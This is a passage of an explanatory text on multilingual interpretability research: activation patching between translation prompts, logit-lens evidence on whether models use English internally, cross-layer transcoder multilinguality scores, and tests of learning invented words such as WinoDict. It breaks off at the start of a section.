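Lindsey and colleagues had to find Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for heat before they could make it give the opposite of "hot" in French or Chinese. A simpler intervention copies a whole activation from one prompt into another and needs no sparse autoencoder or transcoder. Dumas and colleagues used this form of activation patching to test whether a model can translate a concept whose activation comes from a prompt in other languages.

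### Copying the activation at the end of the prompt

Dumas and colleagues used prompts like the earlier one for "cat". Each lists five translations and ends with a new word and an opening quotation mark. In one example, the source prompt is for translating German "Buch" (book) into Italian, and the target prompt is for translating French "citron" (lemon) into Chinese. They ran Llama 2 7B on the source prompt and saved the activation at the final quotation mark after a chosen layer. They then ran the model on the target prompt and replaced the activation at the same position and layer with the saved one. The remaining layers still had access to the rest of the target prompt, including "citron".

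Because the prompts differ in both the concept and the output language, there are four answers to track:

| | In Chinese | In Italian |
|---|---|---|
| LEMON | 柠檬 | limone |
| BOOK | 书 | libro |

Without a patch, the model should give the Chinese word for lemon. If the copied activation determines both the concept and the language, the model should answer "libro".

A language often has several correct words for a concept. For example, the French for SHOP can be "commerce", "magasin" or "boutique". Dumas and colleagues took all the words for each concept from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and added up the probabilities of their first tokens. But words for different concepts can share a first token. If the tokenizer split both "libro" (book) and "limone" (lemon) after "li", a high probability for "li" could come from either concept. They therefore discarded every pair of concepts that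 shared a first token in any language they tracked.

Averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, the most probable answer depended on the layer:

| Layer of the copied activation | Most probable answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | LEMON in Chinese |
| 12 to about 16 | LEMON in Italian |
| about 16 to 31 | BOOK in Italian |

At the layers in the middle row, the copied activation already specifies that the answer should be in Italian but doesn't yet contain BOOK, so the later layers take the concept from "citron" in the target prompt and produce "limone". From about layer 16, the copied activation also contains BOOK. Dumas and colleagues conclude that the model determines the output language before the concept.

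This is the order in which the information reaches the last token, but the model may have processed the word "citron" much earlier. Dumas and colleagues tested what the last token contains before layer 12. They used source prompts in the same format but with random words in random languages, so that the model couldn't infer any task. Copying activations from these prompts at layers 0 to 11 didn't lower the accuracy. In those layers, the quotation mark seems to indicate only that a translation goes there.

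The order may also be specific to the task or the model. In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B, the peak for "limone" was smaller, which suggests that the language and the concept arrive at overlapping layers. According to Dumas and colleagues, Fierro and colleagues (2025) found the opposite order when they studied how multilingual models recall facts.

### Copying the activation at the word

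The remaining answer, BOOK in Chinese, was never the most probable one in this experiment. By the time the last token contained BOOK, it also contained the instruction to answer in Italian. To move the concept alone, Dumas and colleagues copied the activations at the last token of "Buch" to the last token of "citron", at every layer from a starting layer $j$ to the final layer. They used this range of layers because the quotation mark seems to accumulate the concept over several layers and would otherwise also contain some of LEMON.

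The model now gave the Chinese word for BOOK with high probability, as long as the copying started at layer 15 or earlier. If it started later, the model's representation of the quotation mark already contained LEMON.

This result could come from a shared concept or from a link between separate German and Chinese entries, because replacing nearly all the activations at a word is much like writing "Buch" in place of "citron" in the French prompt. To tell the two apart, Dumas and colleagues needed an activation that no word in any single language would produce.

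### The averaging argument

If concept and language are independent, the activation at a word for concept $C$ in language $\ell_i$ is $h_i = z_C + z_{\ell_i}$, as with "Katze" earlier. The average over $k$ languages is then

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}.$$

The concept part stays intact, and only the language part becomes a mixture. This should do little harm, because the rest of the target prompt still specifies that the answer should be in Chinese. If the model has one mechanism for expressing any concept in Chinese, it can use $\bar h$ as easily as $h_i$.

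If concept and language are entangled, the model needs a separate mechanism to translate each of German "Buch", Dutch "boek" and Spanish "libro" into Chinese. In that case, Dumas and colleagues expected averaging across languages to make these mechanisms interfere and lower the probability of the correct Chinese word.

The source prompts asked for translations of words from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The target prompt again asked for a French-to-Chinese translation. Patching in the average activation from the source prompts made the correct word more probable than patching in an activation from a single German-to-Italian prompt.

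Averaging helped because it combined different language pairs, not because it removed random differences between prompts. As a control, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different example words, and this brought no improvement. They found the same pattern with Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

Because the first token is only a small part of an answer, they also had models write definitions. The target prompt listed words with their definitions and ended with a new word. At that word, they replaced the activations in every layer with the average activations for a different concept and let the model write a definition. They scored the definition by comparing its sentence embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a text, with those of BabelNet's definitions. The baselines were the definition the model wrote when asked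 about the word directly, the one it wrote when the prompt contained the word in a foreign language, and the word itself.

With Llama 2 7B, the patched definitions scored about as well as those from direct prompting, or better. Activations averaged across languages did slightly better than activations from one language. Activations from translation prompts and from definition prompts worked about equally well, so a word's activation can be useful for tasks other than the one in which the model computed it. Dumas and colleagues found the same trends in Aya and Gemma 2 2B.

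### Could separate entries survive averaging?

Independence and full entanglement are the two extremes. Between them, an activation could have a shared part and a part specific to the word in its language:

$$h_i = z_C + z_{\ell_i} + e_{C,i}$$

If the specific parts $e_{C,i}$ have the same average squared length $s^2$ and are unrelated across languages, their mean over $k$ languages has an average squared length of only $s^2/k$. Suppose the shared part has length 1 and the specific part, at right angles to it, has length 2. Measured by squared length, the shared part then makes up $1/(1+4)$, or 20%, of what the activation contains about the concept. Averaging over five languages raises this to $1/(1+4/5)$, or about 56%. Averaging could therefore help a model whose concepts are mostly language-specific, perhaps more than it helps one whose concepts are fully shared.

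Even completely separate entries could survive. If the later layers computed the score of each possible answer as a weighted sum of the activation, then

$$w^\top \bar h = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} w^\top h_i,$$

so the average activation would produce the average of the scores. Suppose that, in choosing the Chinese word for book, the German entry gives 3 points to the right word and 4 to a wrong one, the Dutch entry gives 5 and 2, and the Spanish entry gives 4 and 2. German alone leads to the wrong answer, but the averages are 4 and about 2.7, so the right word wins. Dumas and colleagues themselves compare the effect to a majority vote, and separate entries can vote too.

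Besides computing weighted sums, real layers rescale the activation and apply cutoffs, so an entry at a fifth of its normal strength may have no effect. The prediction that averaging fails therefore follows from the entangled account only if the later layers can't use weakened entries, which the experiment doesn't establish. The same-language control doesn't establish it either. It rules out random differences between prompts as the explanation, but it can't distinguish a partly shared concept from a vote among separate entries, because both would need different languages to show a benefit.

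In the main experiment, Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so part of the average came from the correct answer itself. This might explain part of the benefit of averaging, but not the basic transfer, since the single German activation worked without any Chinese. *Can you map it to English?* (2025) controls for a similar problem in multiple-choice questions, where an activation copied from the English version of a question into a version in another language may carry only the symbol of the right option. The paper therefore also runs a control patch and counts only how many more answers change with the real patch than with the control.

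A stricter test of sharing would remove the concept instead of adding it. The researcher would compute the direction for BOOK from four languages and subtract it from the activation at the word for book in a fifth. The model should then be unable to translate that word if all five languages share the concept, but should translate it as well as before if their entries are separate. Subtracting the direction for LEMON instead would serve as a control. In related evidence from Boguraev and colleagues, each grammatical direction taken from one language changed the output in another.

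### When shared concepts form during training

In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) applied the averaging test to 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B, saved at different points in its training. They used 398 nouns from a hand-translated collection, combined into 256 pairs of source and target concepts. The nouns included abstract ones such as "poverty", whereas Dumas and colleagues had used only words for things that can be drawn.

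Their design also avoids the problem with Chinese, because the averages leave out English and both languages of the target prompt. To test translation from French into English, for example, they averaged over 42 pairs of other languages. For answers in Chinese, however, the average still included Cantonese, which shares many written words with Mandarin.

They scored the whole word because "organ" and "organizer" may begin with the same token. For comparison, they measured how often the model translated the source concept correctly without a patch. For example, when the patch carried MILL into a prompt containing the Estonian word for skirt, they compared the result with an ordinary translation of the Estonian word for mill.

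For most language pairs, patching in the average was at least as accurate as ordinary translation throughout training. The first checkpoint came after about 48 billion tokens, just over 1% of the total. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concepts form early. But the evidence from the first two checkpoints is weak because many of the answers were gibberish. The test can detect a shared concept only once the model can translate at all, so it can't show whether sharing begins before that.

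Körner and colleagues found some evidence against the idea that a model first builds separate concepts for each language and merges them later. As a control, they copied activations from prompts in which the model only had to repeat an English word. English made up half of the training data for most of training, so its concepts should be well developed early. Early in training, these activations worked best when the answer was in English, but the averaged activations worked almost as well. For answers in Chinese and Russian, the averaged activations worked as well or better.

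Riemenschneider and Frank studied the same development in an earlier paper, *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025). They described a shift from language-specific to shared neurons, the individual units within a layer. They used BLOOM, a multilingual model with only four to eight public checkpoints, depending on its size. The two findings may be compatible, because a patch can succeed as soon as the languages share enough of a concept to determine the answer, even if many neurons still respond to only one language.

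Accuracy also depended on the output language. Patching improved on ordinary translation most when the output was English, less for Chinese and least for Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. The input language mattered less than in ordinary translation, as expected, since the patch replaces the input word. Translation from and into less common languages, such as Estonian and Finnish, improved in the last tenth of training. At that stage, the developers added translated texts that paired many languages directly with each other, whereas earlier translated texts had mostly been paired with English. They also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34%, so the improvement may have more than one cause.

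Körner and colleagues repeated the test on Apertus 8B, a multilingual model, and OLMo-2 7B, whose training text was meant to be English. In Apertus, patching worked at the first available checkpoint, after 210 billion training tokens. In OLMo-2, patching improved gradually, and copying from English usually worked better than averaging over other languages.

### Why patched translations can look better

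To find out why patching sometimes worked better than ordinary translation, Körner and colleagues examined individual answers. French "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and without a patch the model sometimes answered "avocado" when the expected answer was "attorney". The patch was an average over languages that mostly have different words for the two, and with it the model answered "attorney". Without a patch, the model also copied French "tour" into English unchanged, but with the patch it gave the expected "tower".

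In these cases, the average helped by making the intended meaning clear, not by making the model better at translating. The French word alone was ambiguous or looked like an English one. Part of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found may have the same cause, since a single German word can also be ambiguous. Counting all of a concept's synonyms as correct doesn't prevent this, because an ambiguous word can still lead the model to a different concept, which words in other languages will often rule out.

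Another control shows that patching itself can reduce accuracy. When Körner and colleagues patched in the activation from a single prompt with the same two languages as the target prompt, the model was no more accurate than without a patch, and often less accurate in languages with less training data. They suggest that the patch did not completely overwrite the target prompt's own concept. Comparing averaged activations with both this control and ordinary translation helps separate the effect of averaging from the effect of patching.

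Native speakers also classified the wrong answers in English and Chinese and some of those in Russian. These answers were more often partly right than completely wrong. For example, the model might answer "dress" for SKIRT, "drink" for LIQUOR or "arrow" for ARCHER. The averaged activations therefore carried some of the meaning even when the model missed the exact word, which an exact-match score would not show. Patching failed more often for rarer English words, and for the rarest it did worse than ordinary translation from French and Spanish. This agrees with Riemenschneider and Frank's prediction, from their arithmetic experiments, that rare concepts align less reliably.

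### Patching between separately trained models

All of these experiments copy activations within one model, but Zhou and colleagues copied them between single-language models. They gave the English model a sentence such as "The capital of France is" and saved its activations at the name of the country. They then inserted those activations into the German model at the name of a different country and checked whether "Paris" became more probable.

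Before inserting the activations, they applied the rotation that they had fitted on translated sentences. For each layer, it is the $W$ that brings the English activations $X$ as close as possible to the German activations $Y$:

$$\min_W \lVert XW - Y\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad W^\top W = I$$

They used the same rotations, without refitting them, for seven kinds of fact. These are the percentages of successful patches for the five with the most examples:

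| Fact | German model's own activations | Rotated English activations | Random activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97.6 | 79.7 | 48.5 |
| City to country | 96.2 | 74.7 | 43.3 |
| Country to continent | 87.9 | 53.3 | 5.3 |
| Landmark to city | 76.7 | 60.7 | 38.9 |
| Work to author | 54.5 | 47.0 | 17.4 |

The German model's own activations indicate how well a patch can work when no translation is needed. The random activations had the same average and covariance as the English model's. Their success rate ranged from 5% to 49%, so chance isn't 50% for every kind of fact. Rotated activations did better than random ones in all five cases.

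These percentages overstate how often the German model changed its answer. Zhou and colleagues write that the patch "flips" the prediction, but they count any increase in the new answer's probability as a success, even if the original answer remains far more probable. "Paris" might also become more probable only because the patch disrupts the original answer, which makes other capitals more probable too. Random activations control for this only in part, since they don't resemble the activation for any country's name. A better control would insert the rotated activation for a third country, such as Spain, and check that the probability of "Paris" rises less than it does with the activation for France.

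Zhou and colleagues also inserted the English activations without rotating them. In tests on capitals with five target languages, the success rate fell clearly below 50%, while random activations stayed close to 50%. A 2026 workshop study, *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, had reported that unrotated activations steer another model's predictions toward their meaning, most strongly in the early and middle layers. It used models from the same family, Goldfish. Its abstract compares the CKA scores with a baseline but gives no baseline for the patches, so the result from Zhou and colleagues is better evidence on whether unrotated patches work.

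The failure of unrotated patches makes the results from multilingual models more impressive, because the patches used by Dumas and colleagues and by Körner and colleagues worked without rotation. Similar arrangements of concepts aren't enough for raw copying to work, so joint training must also make one language's activations usable in another, either by giving the languages common directions or by training the later layers to use several sets of directions.

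### Simple nouns in lists of translations

The choice of concepts in these studies favours finding shared representations. Dumas and colleagues used common nouns for concrete objects, and Körner and colleagues also used only nouns. Every concept also needed a translation in each language of the experiment, which excludes words without an equivalent. Dumas and colleagues give the example of German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of solitude and closeness to nature when alone in the woods. The averaging test can't show how a model represents such a word, because there are no translations to average it with. The test also doesn't reveal finer differences in meaning between words that dictionaries treat as translations.

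The task may also favour shared representations. To continue a list of translations, a model has to separate a word's meaning from its language, which it doesn't have to do to answer a French question about a French text. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, found that models answered multiple-choice reasoning questions inconsistently across languages. They attribute this to representations that differ between languages, and report that larger models, although more multilingual, are more likely to depart from the shared ones. Their evidence comes from similarity scores and reading intermediate layers as words, so it doesn't establish which representations the models use. Patching a concept from one language into a reasoning question in another would test that more directly.

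## Whether the shared representation is English

The patching experiments do not show whether the concept that several languages share is language-neutral or English. If Llama 2 translated German "Buch", Dutch "boek" and Spanish "libro" into English in its early layers, averaging the three activations would average three copies of the English BOOK, and the patch would work as well as with a language-neutral concept. Such translation is plausible because English dominates the training text of most models.

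### The logit lens

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for this translation in Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They used the logit lens, a method that a pseudonymous researcher called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The logit lens applies the model's output layer, the final step that gives the next-token probabilities, early, to the activation $h_j$ after layer $j$:

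$$p_j = \text{softmax}\big(U\,\text{norm}(h_j)\big)$$

Here $\text{norm}$ rescales the activation, $U$ contains one output vector for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. The most probable token is the one the model would produce if it stopped after layer $j$.

Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. The model had to translate a German, French or Russian word into Chinese, repeat a Chinese word, or fill in the missing word in a Chinese sentence. They recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent at every layer.

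When a Llama 2 model translated French "fleur" into Chinese, the middle layers gave "flower" and only the last ones gave 花. In the largest Llama 2, which has 80 layers, neither language stood out in the first 40. English dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese after that. The smaller models showed the same order when translating and when filling in missing words. Even when a model only had to repeat a word, English usually came first, although for Chinese words the English and Chinese probabilities rose together. Wendler and colleagues suggest this is because all their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German ones and 13% of the Russian ones.

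The model may be translating "fleur" into "flower" and then into 花. Wendler and colleagues think it more likely that the middle layers represent the concept FLOWER, and that this representation happens to lie closer to the output vector for "flower" than to the one for 花.

A small example shows how this could happen. Let the output vector for "flower" be $(2, 1)$ and the one for 花 be $(1.5, -1)$, where the first number stands for the concept and the second for the language. The activation $(4, 0)$ contains the concept but no language. Its scores are 8 for "flower" and 6 for 花, which gives "flower" 88% of the probability that the two words share. If a later layer changes the activation to $(4, -3)$, the scores become 5 and 9, and 花 gets 98%. The logit lens would show English first, although the activation never contained anything specific to English, because "flower" has a stronger link to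 the concept than 花 does. Wendler and colleagues attribute this stronger link to the amount of English in training.

Wendler and colleagues also measured how closely the activations aligned with the full set of output vectors. On a scale where 100% is typical of an output vector, the alignment stayed near 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. During the English phase, most of the activation therefore lay in directions that the logit lens barely detects. They take this as support for a concept space that leans toward English. But a model that had translated "fleur" into "flower" would also have to store the context and the target language, so the measurement doesn't rule out translation.

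### What other probes find in the same activations

If the middle layers worked in English, methods other than the logit lens should also identify the language as English. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, tested this with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each layer, they modelled where the activations of each language usually lie, then calculated which language a new activation most resembled. They compared this geometric probe with the logit lens on 882 exam questions in ten languages, none of them English.

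The logit lens assigned much more probability to English than the geometric probe did, while the geometric probe assigned more to the language of the question. The two methods differed most in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. In Apertus, which is more multilingual, the geometric probe sometimes identified a language other than the question's, but almost never English.

Bayazit and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to each layer's activations before passing them to the output layer. Its predictions also favoured the language of the question. This is weak evidence against a pivot because the correction is trained to predict the model's final output. Wendler and colleagues had avoided the tuned lens because this training could hide an English intermediate step.

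Bayazit and colleagues conclude that they can't say which probe is right. The geometric probe learns from ordinary text in each language, so it may respond to script or tokenization. It also has to divide its probability among actual languages, so it can't directly identify a neutral activation.

The English words could also reflect a default output language. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) applied the logit lens to translations from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian. English function words, such as articles and prepositions, had a probability of 1.2% at layer 16, 47% at layer 22 and 3% by layer 33. In translations into Russian, the probability of Cyrillic characters stayed at 10% or less through layer 23 and reached 97% at layer 33. Patching produced a similar sequence. The paper concludes that the middle layers default to English and other common languages in the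 Latin script before switching to the target language. The prompts gave the words to translate in English, which may have strengthened the effect. But function words carry little of the concept, so their rise suggests that some of the English in the middle layers is unrelated to translating the concept.

### English words and English steering vectors

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the shared representation is English. They had four models continue prompts in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each generated word had appeared inside the model. In Mandarin, it had appeared for 71% of the words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, the most multilingual of the four. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions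 and articles rarely did in Llama and Aya.

Some matches in European languages are uninformative because the word is spelled the same in English, such as "water" in Dutch. The percentages also need a baseline, since a likely word might appear inside the model in several languages. One baseline would be how often the German equivalent appears while the model writes French.

Schut and colleagues then changed the models' activations to steer what they wrote. To make a model write about love, for example, they could subtract the activation for "hate" from the one for "love" and add the difference, called a steering vector, to the model's activations as it generated text. They counted a trial as a success if the sentence was coherent and contained the intended word. Steering vectors from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. They argue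 that if the models used a universal space, vectors from all the languages would have worked about equally well.

This shows that English has an advantage, but not necessarily that the model translates into English. A model trained on far more English text may represent English sentences more accurately, so an English steering vector would be a cleaner estimate of a concept that all the languages share.

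*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) fits most of these results. It proposes that models place inputs with similar meanings close together in a shared space in the middle layers, which can be interpreted with the logit lens through the model's dominant training language. Interventions in English also affected how models processed other languages. The paper reports similar behaviour in models that process images and audio. An image isn't written in any language, so English words can appear in the middle layers without a foreign word to translate, though they might still come from an implicit English caption.

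Some systems translate into English openly, which is easier to test. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that could use a translation tool. After controlling for the length of the agents' work, it found that removing the tool made their behaviour less consistent across languages, especially for the models that used it most. This shows that the agents relied on translated text, but it provides little evidence about the language of their activations.

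### Training on other languages, or without English

If English appears because it dominates the training data, a different mixture of languages should produce a different intermediate language. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) compared Llama with two models trained on much more Japanese. When the answer was in Japanese, Llama's middle layers showed English. Swallow, which had further training on Japanese text, showed both English and a noticeable amount of Japanese. In LLM-jp, which was trained on English and Japanese text, English was almost absent when the model repeated Japanese words or filled in missing ones. So English doesn't dominate the middle layers of every language model. But these models differ in more than their training languages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language mixture.

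In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues varied the share of English in the training data. They trained four 12-layer models, each with about 178 million parameters, on text that was 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% English, with the rest split equally among German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They trained a fifth model on equal amounts of those four languages and no English. All the models used a tokenizer trained on equal amounts of the five languages.

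Harrasse and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders for their models, like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and counted how often each feature was active in each language. From these counts they computed a multilingual score for every feature,

$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{\ell} p_\ell(f)\log p_\ell(f),$$

where $p_\ell(f)$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language $\ell$. A feature that is active in only one language scores 0, and one that is equally active in all five scores 1. A feature divided equally between French and German scores 0.43.

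In all four mixtures with English, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The model trained without English had the same pattern, with a peak at layers 5 and 6. This is the strongest evidence that a model can develop features shared by several languages without having seen any English.

The shared representation in the other models may still not be neutral. A feature for "flower" that became active after the model implicitly translated the word from any language into English would also have a high multilingual score, because the score measures how many languages use a feature. Two models with the same score could differ in how close their features lie to English output tokens. Even the model without English might use French as a pivot. Applying the logit lens to that model would help test this, and training a model on data that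 is 90% Arabic would help show whether Arabic takes the place of English.

Harrasse and colleagues call the shared pattern a property of the architecture, but they didn't find it in the 4-layer models they also trained. They found it in Llama 3.2 1B, which suggests that depth matters and that the result isn't limited to their own models.

The mix of languages in the training text still affected how well a model could use the shared features in each language. In the model trained on 90% English, a group of features for men and women was inactive when the model was prompted in Arabic for the opposite of "men". Arabic made up 2.5% of that model's training text. The group became active in Arabic once the English share was down to 50%. Adding the missing features to the first model's activations produced the right Arabic answer.

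Harrasse and colleagues also report that the overlap between English-specific features and those of other languages grew from about 77% to 84% as the English share increased. These figures are hard to reconcile with their definition. They count a feature as specific to a language if at least half the sequences that activate it are in that language, so a feature could be specific to two languages only if exactly half of those sequences were in each.

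Other languages also affect how models represent English. *Double Trouble* (2026) used 40 models. Each bilingual model learned English and one of eight other languages. The researchers aligned pairs of models using 3,000 common English words, then compared 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. The second language changed how the English concepts related to each other. If this also holds for large multilingual models, other languages shape their English concepts too.

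### Two uncles and one English word

Words with no exact English equivalent could show whether the shared representation is English. *Translating the Untranslatable* (2026) distinguishes words for things that another culture doesn't have from words that are more or less specific than their translation. Words that differ in specificity make the better test, because researchers know in advance what information the English word would lose.

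Hindi has separate words for a father's elder brother ("tau") and younger brother ("chacha"). Chinese does too (伯父 and 叔叔), but English uses "uncle" for both. If a model translates Hindi into Chinese through the English word, it should lose the difference in age. If its concept space is only closer to English than to other languages, it can keep the two concepts separate even when the logit lens shows "uncle" for both.

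A correct translation alone would not settle the question, because later layers can attend to the Hindi word. The researcher would need to find a layer where the logit lens gives "uncle", copy the last token's activation there, and insert it into a prompt that asks for the Chinese word for something else, such as a lemon. If activations from "tau" and "chacha" produce the two correct Chinese words, the model represents more than "uncle" at that layer. An activation from the English word "uncle" would show which Chinese word the model produces by default. The model could still pass by forming the phrase "father's elder brother" internally, so success would rule out only translation into the single word "uncle".

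For ordinary words, a researcher could remove the direction in the middle layers that distinguishes English from the other languages. If the model uses English as an intermediate step when translating from French into Chinese, this should ruin the translation. Removing the corresponding direction for German would serve as a control.

Several studies from 2026 examine such words, but not with these tests. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) presents a benchmark for kinship terms in Hindi, Chinese and other languages. It notes that models may use a general or more frequent term even when the prompt specifies the relationship. This might suggest that the distinction is lost because the model represents the concept in English, but a preference for common words could also cause it.

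*Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) examined activations for Korean and English emotion adjectives in five models trained only on those two languages. Nineteen of the Korean words and 27 of the English ones had no single-word equivalent in the other language. For each word, the researchers found the most similar word in the other language. In 94% of the Korean-to-English analyses and 97% of the English-to-Korean ones, the best match was weaker for words without an equivalent. Classifiers using these similarities separated the two kinds of word with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.76.

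The 4,000 analyses in each direction reused the same ten combinations of model and activation type, so the percentages overstate the amount of independent evidence. The results suggest that a Korean word without an English equivalent doesn't simply receive the representation of the nearest English word. However, Jung and colleagues took their activations mainly from the first and last layers, and any conversion into English would occur in the middle layers.

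Colours offer another test, since Russian has separate basic words for dark and light blue. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) compares how six models arrange colours described in up to ten languages, including Russian. Agreement between languages, measured with a form of CKA, ranged from 0.15 to 0.7 and generally fell in the later layers. This measure compares the whole arrangement of colours, so a different division of blue would have little effect on it. A direct test would compare two blues on either side of the Russian boundary with two equally different blues on the same side.

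Comparing single vectors may miss some differences in meaning. Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, discuss the Mandarin expression "xīn kǔ le", which can translate as "worked hard" but also conveys social hierarchy and obligation, depending on the situation. They propose comparing a word's activations across many contexts, because two words can have similar average activations even when the distinctions among their uses don't match. Their paper is mainly theoretical and doesn't show that models lose these distinctions by working in English.

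## Defining a new word in the prompt

A model may have learned the Hindi words "tau" and "chacha" from its training text. Invented words avoid this problem, and the most direct way to introduce one is to define it in the prompt.

OpenAI's researchers tried this informally when they introduced GPT-3 in 2020. They gave the model definitions of invented words and asked it to write an example sentence for each. A "Burringo" was a car with very fast acceleration, and GPT-3 wrote about a father who drives his Burringo to work every day. To "screeg" something was to swing a sword at it, and GPT-3 formed the past tense "screeghed" on its own. The researchers judged all the sentences correct or at least plausible.

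A plausible sentence is weak evidence that GPT-3 learned the full definition, because the same sentence fits many meanings. The sentence about the father driving to work would make as much sense if the new word meant a slow van, so GPT-3 may have used only "car" from the definition. The prompt also let GPT-3 write whatever sentence was easiest.

A stricter test begins with a question whose answer depends on a single word. The researcher replaces that word with an invented one, adds a definition, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Without the definition, accuracy should fall to chance. As a further control, the researcher can change only the definition, which should change the model's answer.

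### Making up a word

In *WINODICT*, Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues (2022) invented words by fitting a simple statistical model to the one-, two- and three-letter sequences in a list of English words, then sampling three-letter sequences and joining them. They rejected any result with a three-letter sequence that no English word contains. "Plest" passes because "ple", "les" and "est" occur in "apple", "unless" and "nest".

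An invented verb also needs a past tense, and an invented noun needs a plural. Eisenschlos and colleagues took the two- to four-letter endings of a sample of inflected forms and used them as a substitution table for the other words. This produced "plested" and some irregular forms.

In these tests, accuracy did not clearly depend on how English the new word looked, how many tokens it had or how much its spelling resembled the word it replaced. The length of the definition mattered more, and accuracy was lowest for the longest quarter of the definitions.

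Famous nonsense words are a poor choice, though. According to *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025), a version of Llama 3 8B sometimes relied on what it had already learned about "wug", a word psychologists have long used in studies of children. "Plest" has been public since 2022, so a new test should use newly invented words. A model may also be biased toward one invented word over another. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) uses two invented words per question and counterbalances them, so that such a bias lowers the score.

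Real words that appeared after a model's training are an alternative to invented ones. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collected 4,271 dated Korean neologisms and tested 21 models on them. Given only the word, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly defined 19.5% of those that appeared after its training data ended. Some new words are compounds whose parts reveal the meaning, and a word may be older than its first recorded use. The control without a definition is therefore even more necessary with real new words than with invented ones.

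### WinoDict

Eisenschlos and colleagues built the WinoDict test from Winograd schemas, pairs of sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated violence. "They" refers to the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second.

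Eisenschlos and colleagues replaced "feared" with "plested" and defined "to plest" as to be scared of something or want to avoid it. In the other sentence, they replaced "advocated" with "sparned", defined as to recommend or support something publicly. They took the definitions from WordNet, a dictionary database. The test has 496 items, 180 from the original Winograd collection and 316 from WinoGrande, a larger, later collection.

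The models didn't have to answer in words. If $x$ is the text before the pronoun, $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the two candidates, and $y$ is all the text after the pronoun, the score is

$$\ln P(y \mid x, o_1) - \ln P(y \mid x, o_2).$$

The model reads the sentence once with "the city councilmen" in place of "they" and once with "the demonstrators". A positive score means the rest of the text is more probable after "the city councilmen", which counts as choosing the councilmen.

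The best model was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. Given five solved examples in the prompt, it answered 78.6% of the Winograd items and 68.5% of the WinoGrande items correctly with the invented words, and 95.6% and 85.8% with the original words. Guessing would score 50%. Ten volunteers, who saw no solved examples, scored 91.7% and 83.3% on the invented words, compared with 65.9% and 60.3% for PaLM without examples. The human figures are rough because each volunteer saw only 15 sentences.

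### The control conditions

Eisenschlos and colleagues varied what PaLM was told about the word and where in the text it was told. These are its accuracies on the Winograd items, in percent, with five solved examples:

| Information about the word | Invented word | Known word with a new meaning | Original word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 | 51.1 | 95.6 |
| Definition before the sentence | 72.2 | 66.1 | 85.5 |
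| Definition after the sentence | 78.6 | 75.6 | 93.8 |
| Synonym before the sentence | 74.1 | 69.4 | 87.2 |
| Synonym after the sentence | 88.4 | 83.3 | 91.6 |

With no information about the invented word's meaning, PaLM scored close to chance, as expected. The two sentences of a pair are identical except for that word, so a model that ignores it gets one right and the other wrong. This control is WinoDict's main advantage over GPT-3's example sentences, because it shows that the model can't get the answer from the rest of the sentence.

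PaLM's headline score of 78.6% comes from placing the definition after the sentence. In that order, PaLM reads "plested" before its definition, and the score depends partly on how well the definition fits the preceding text. PaLM scored 72.2% with the definition first, which is closer to how people introduce a new word.

When Eisenschlos and colleagues put a superfluous definition in front of the original sentence (last column), accuracy fell from 95.6% to 85.5%. About ten points of the remaining 23-point gap between 95.6% and 72.2% may therefore come from the extra text rather than the unfamiliar word.

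A synonym directly identifies the concept the new word stands for, whereas the model has to infer it from a definition. Whether synonyms are easier than definitions depends on the format, however. They were much easier when they came after the sentence. When they came before it, their advantage was only two points, and on the WinoGrande items they did slightly worse than definitions (60.5% against 62.7%).

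### Looking up the known word

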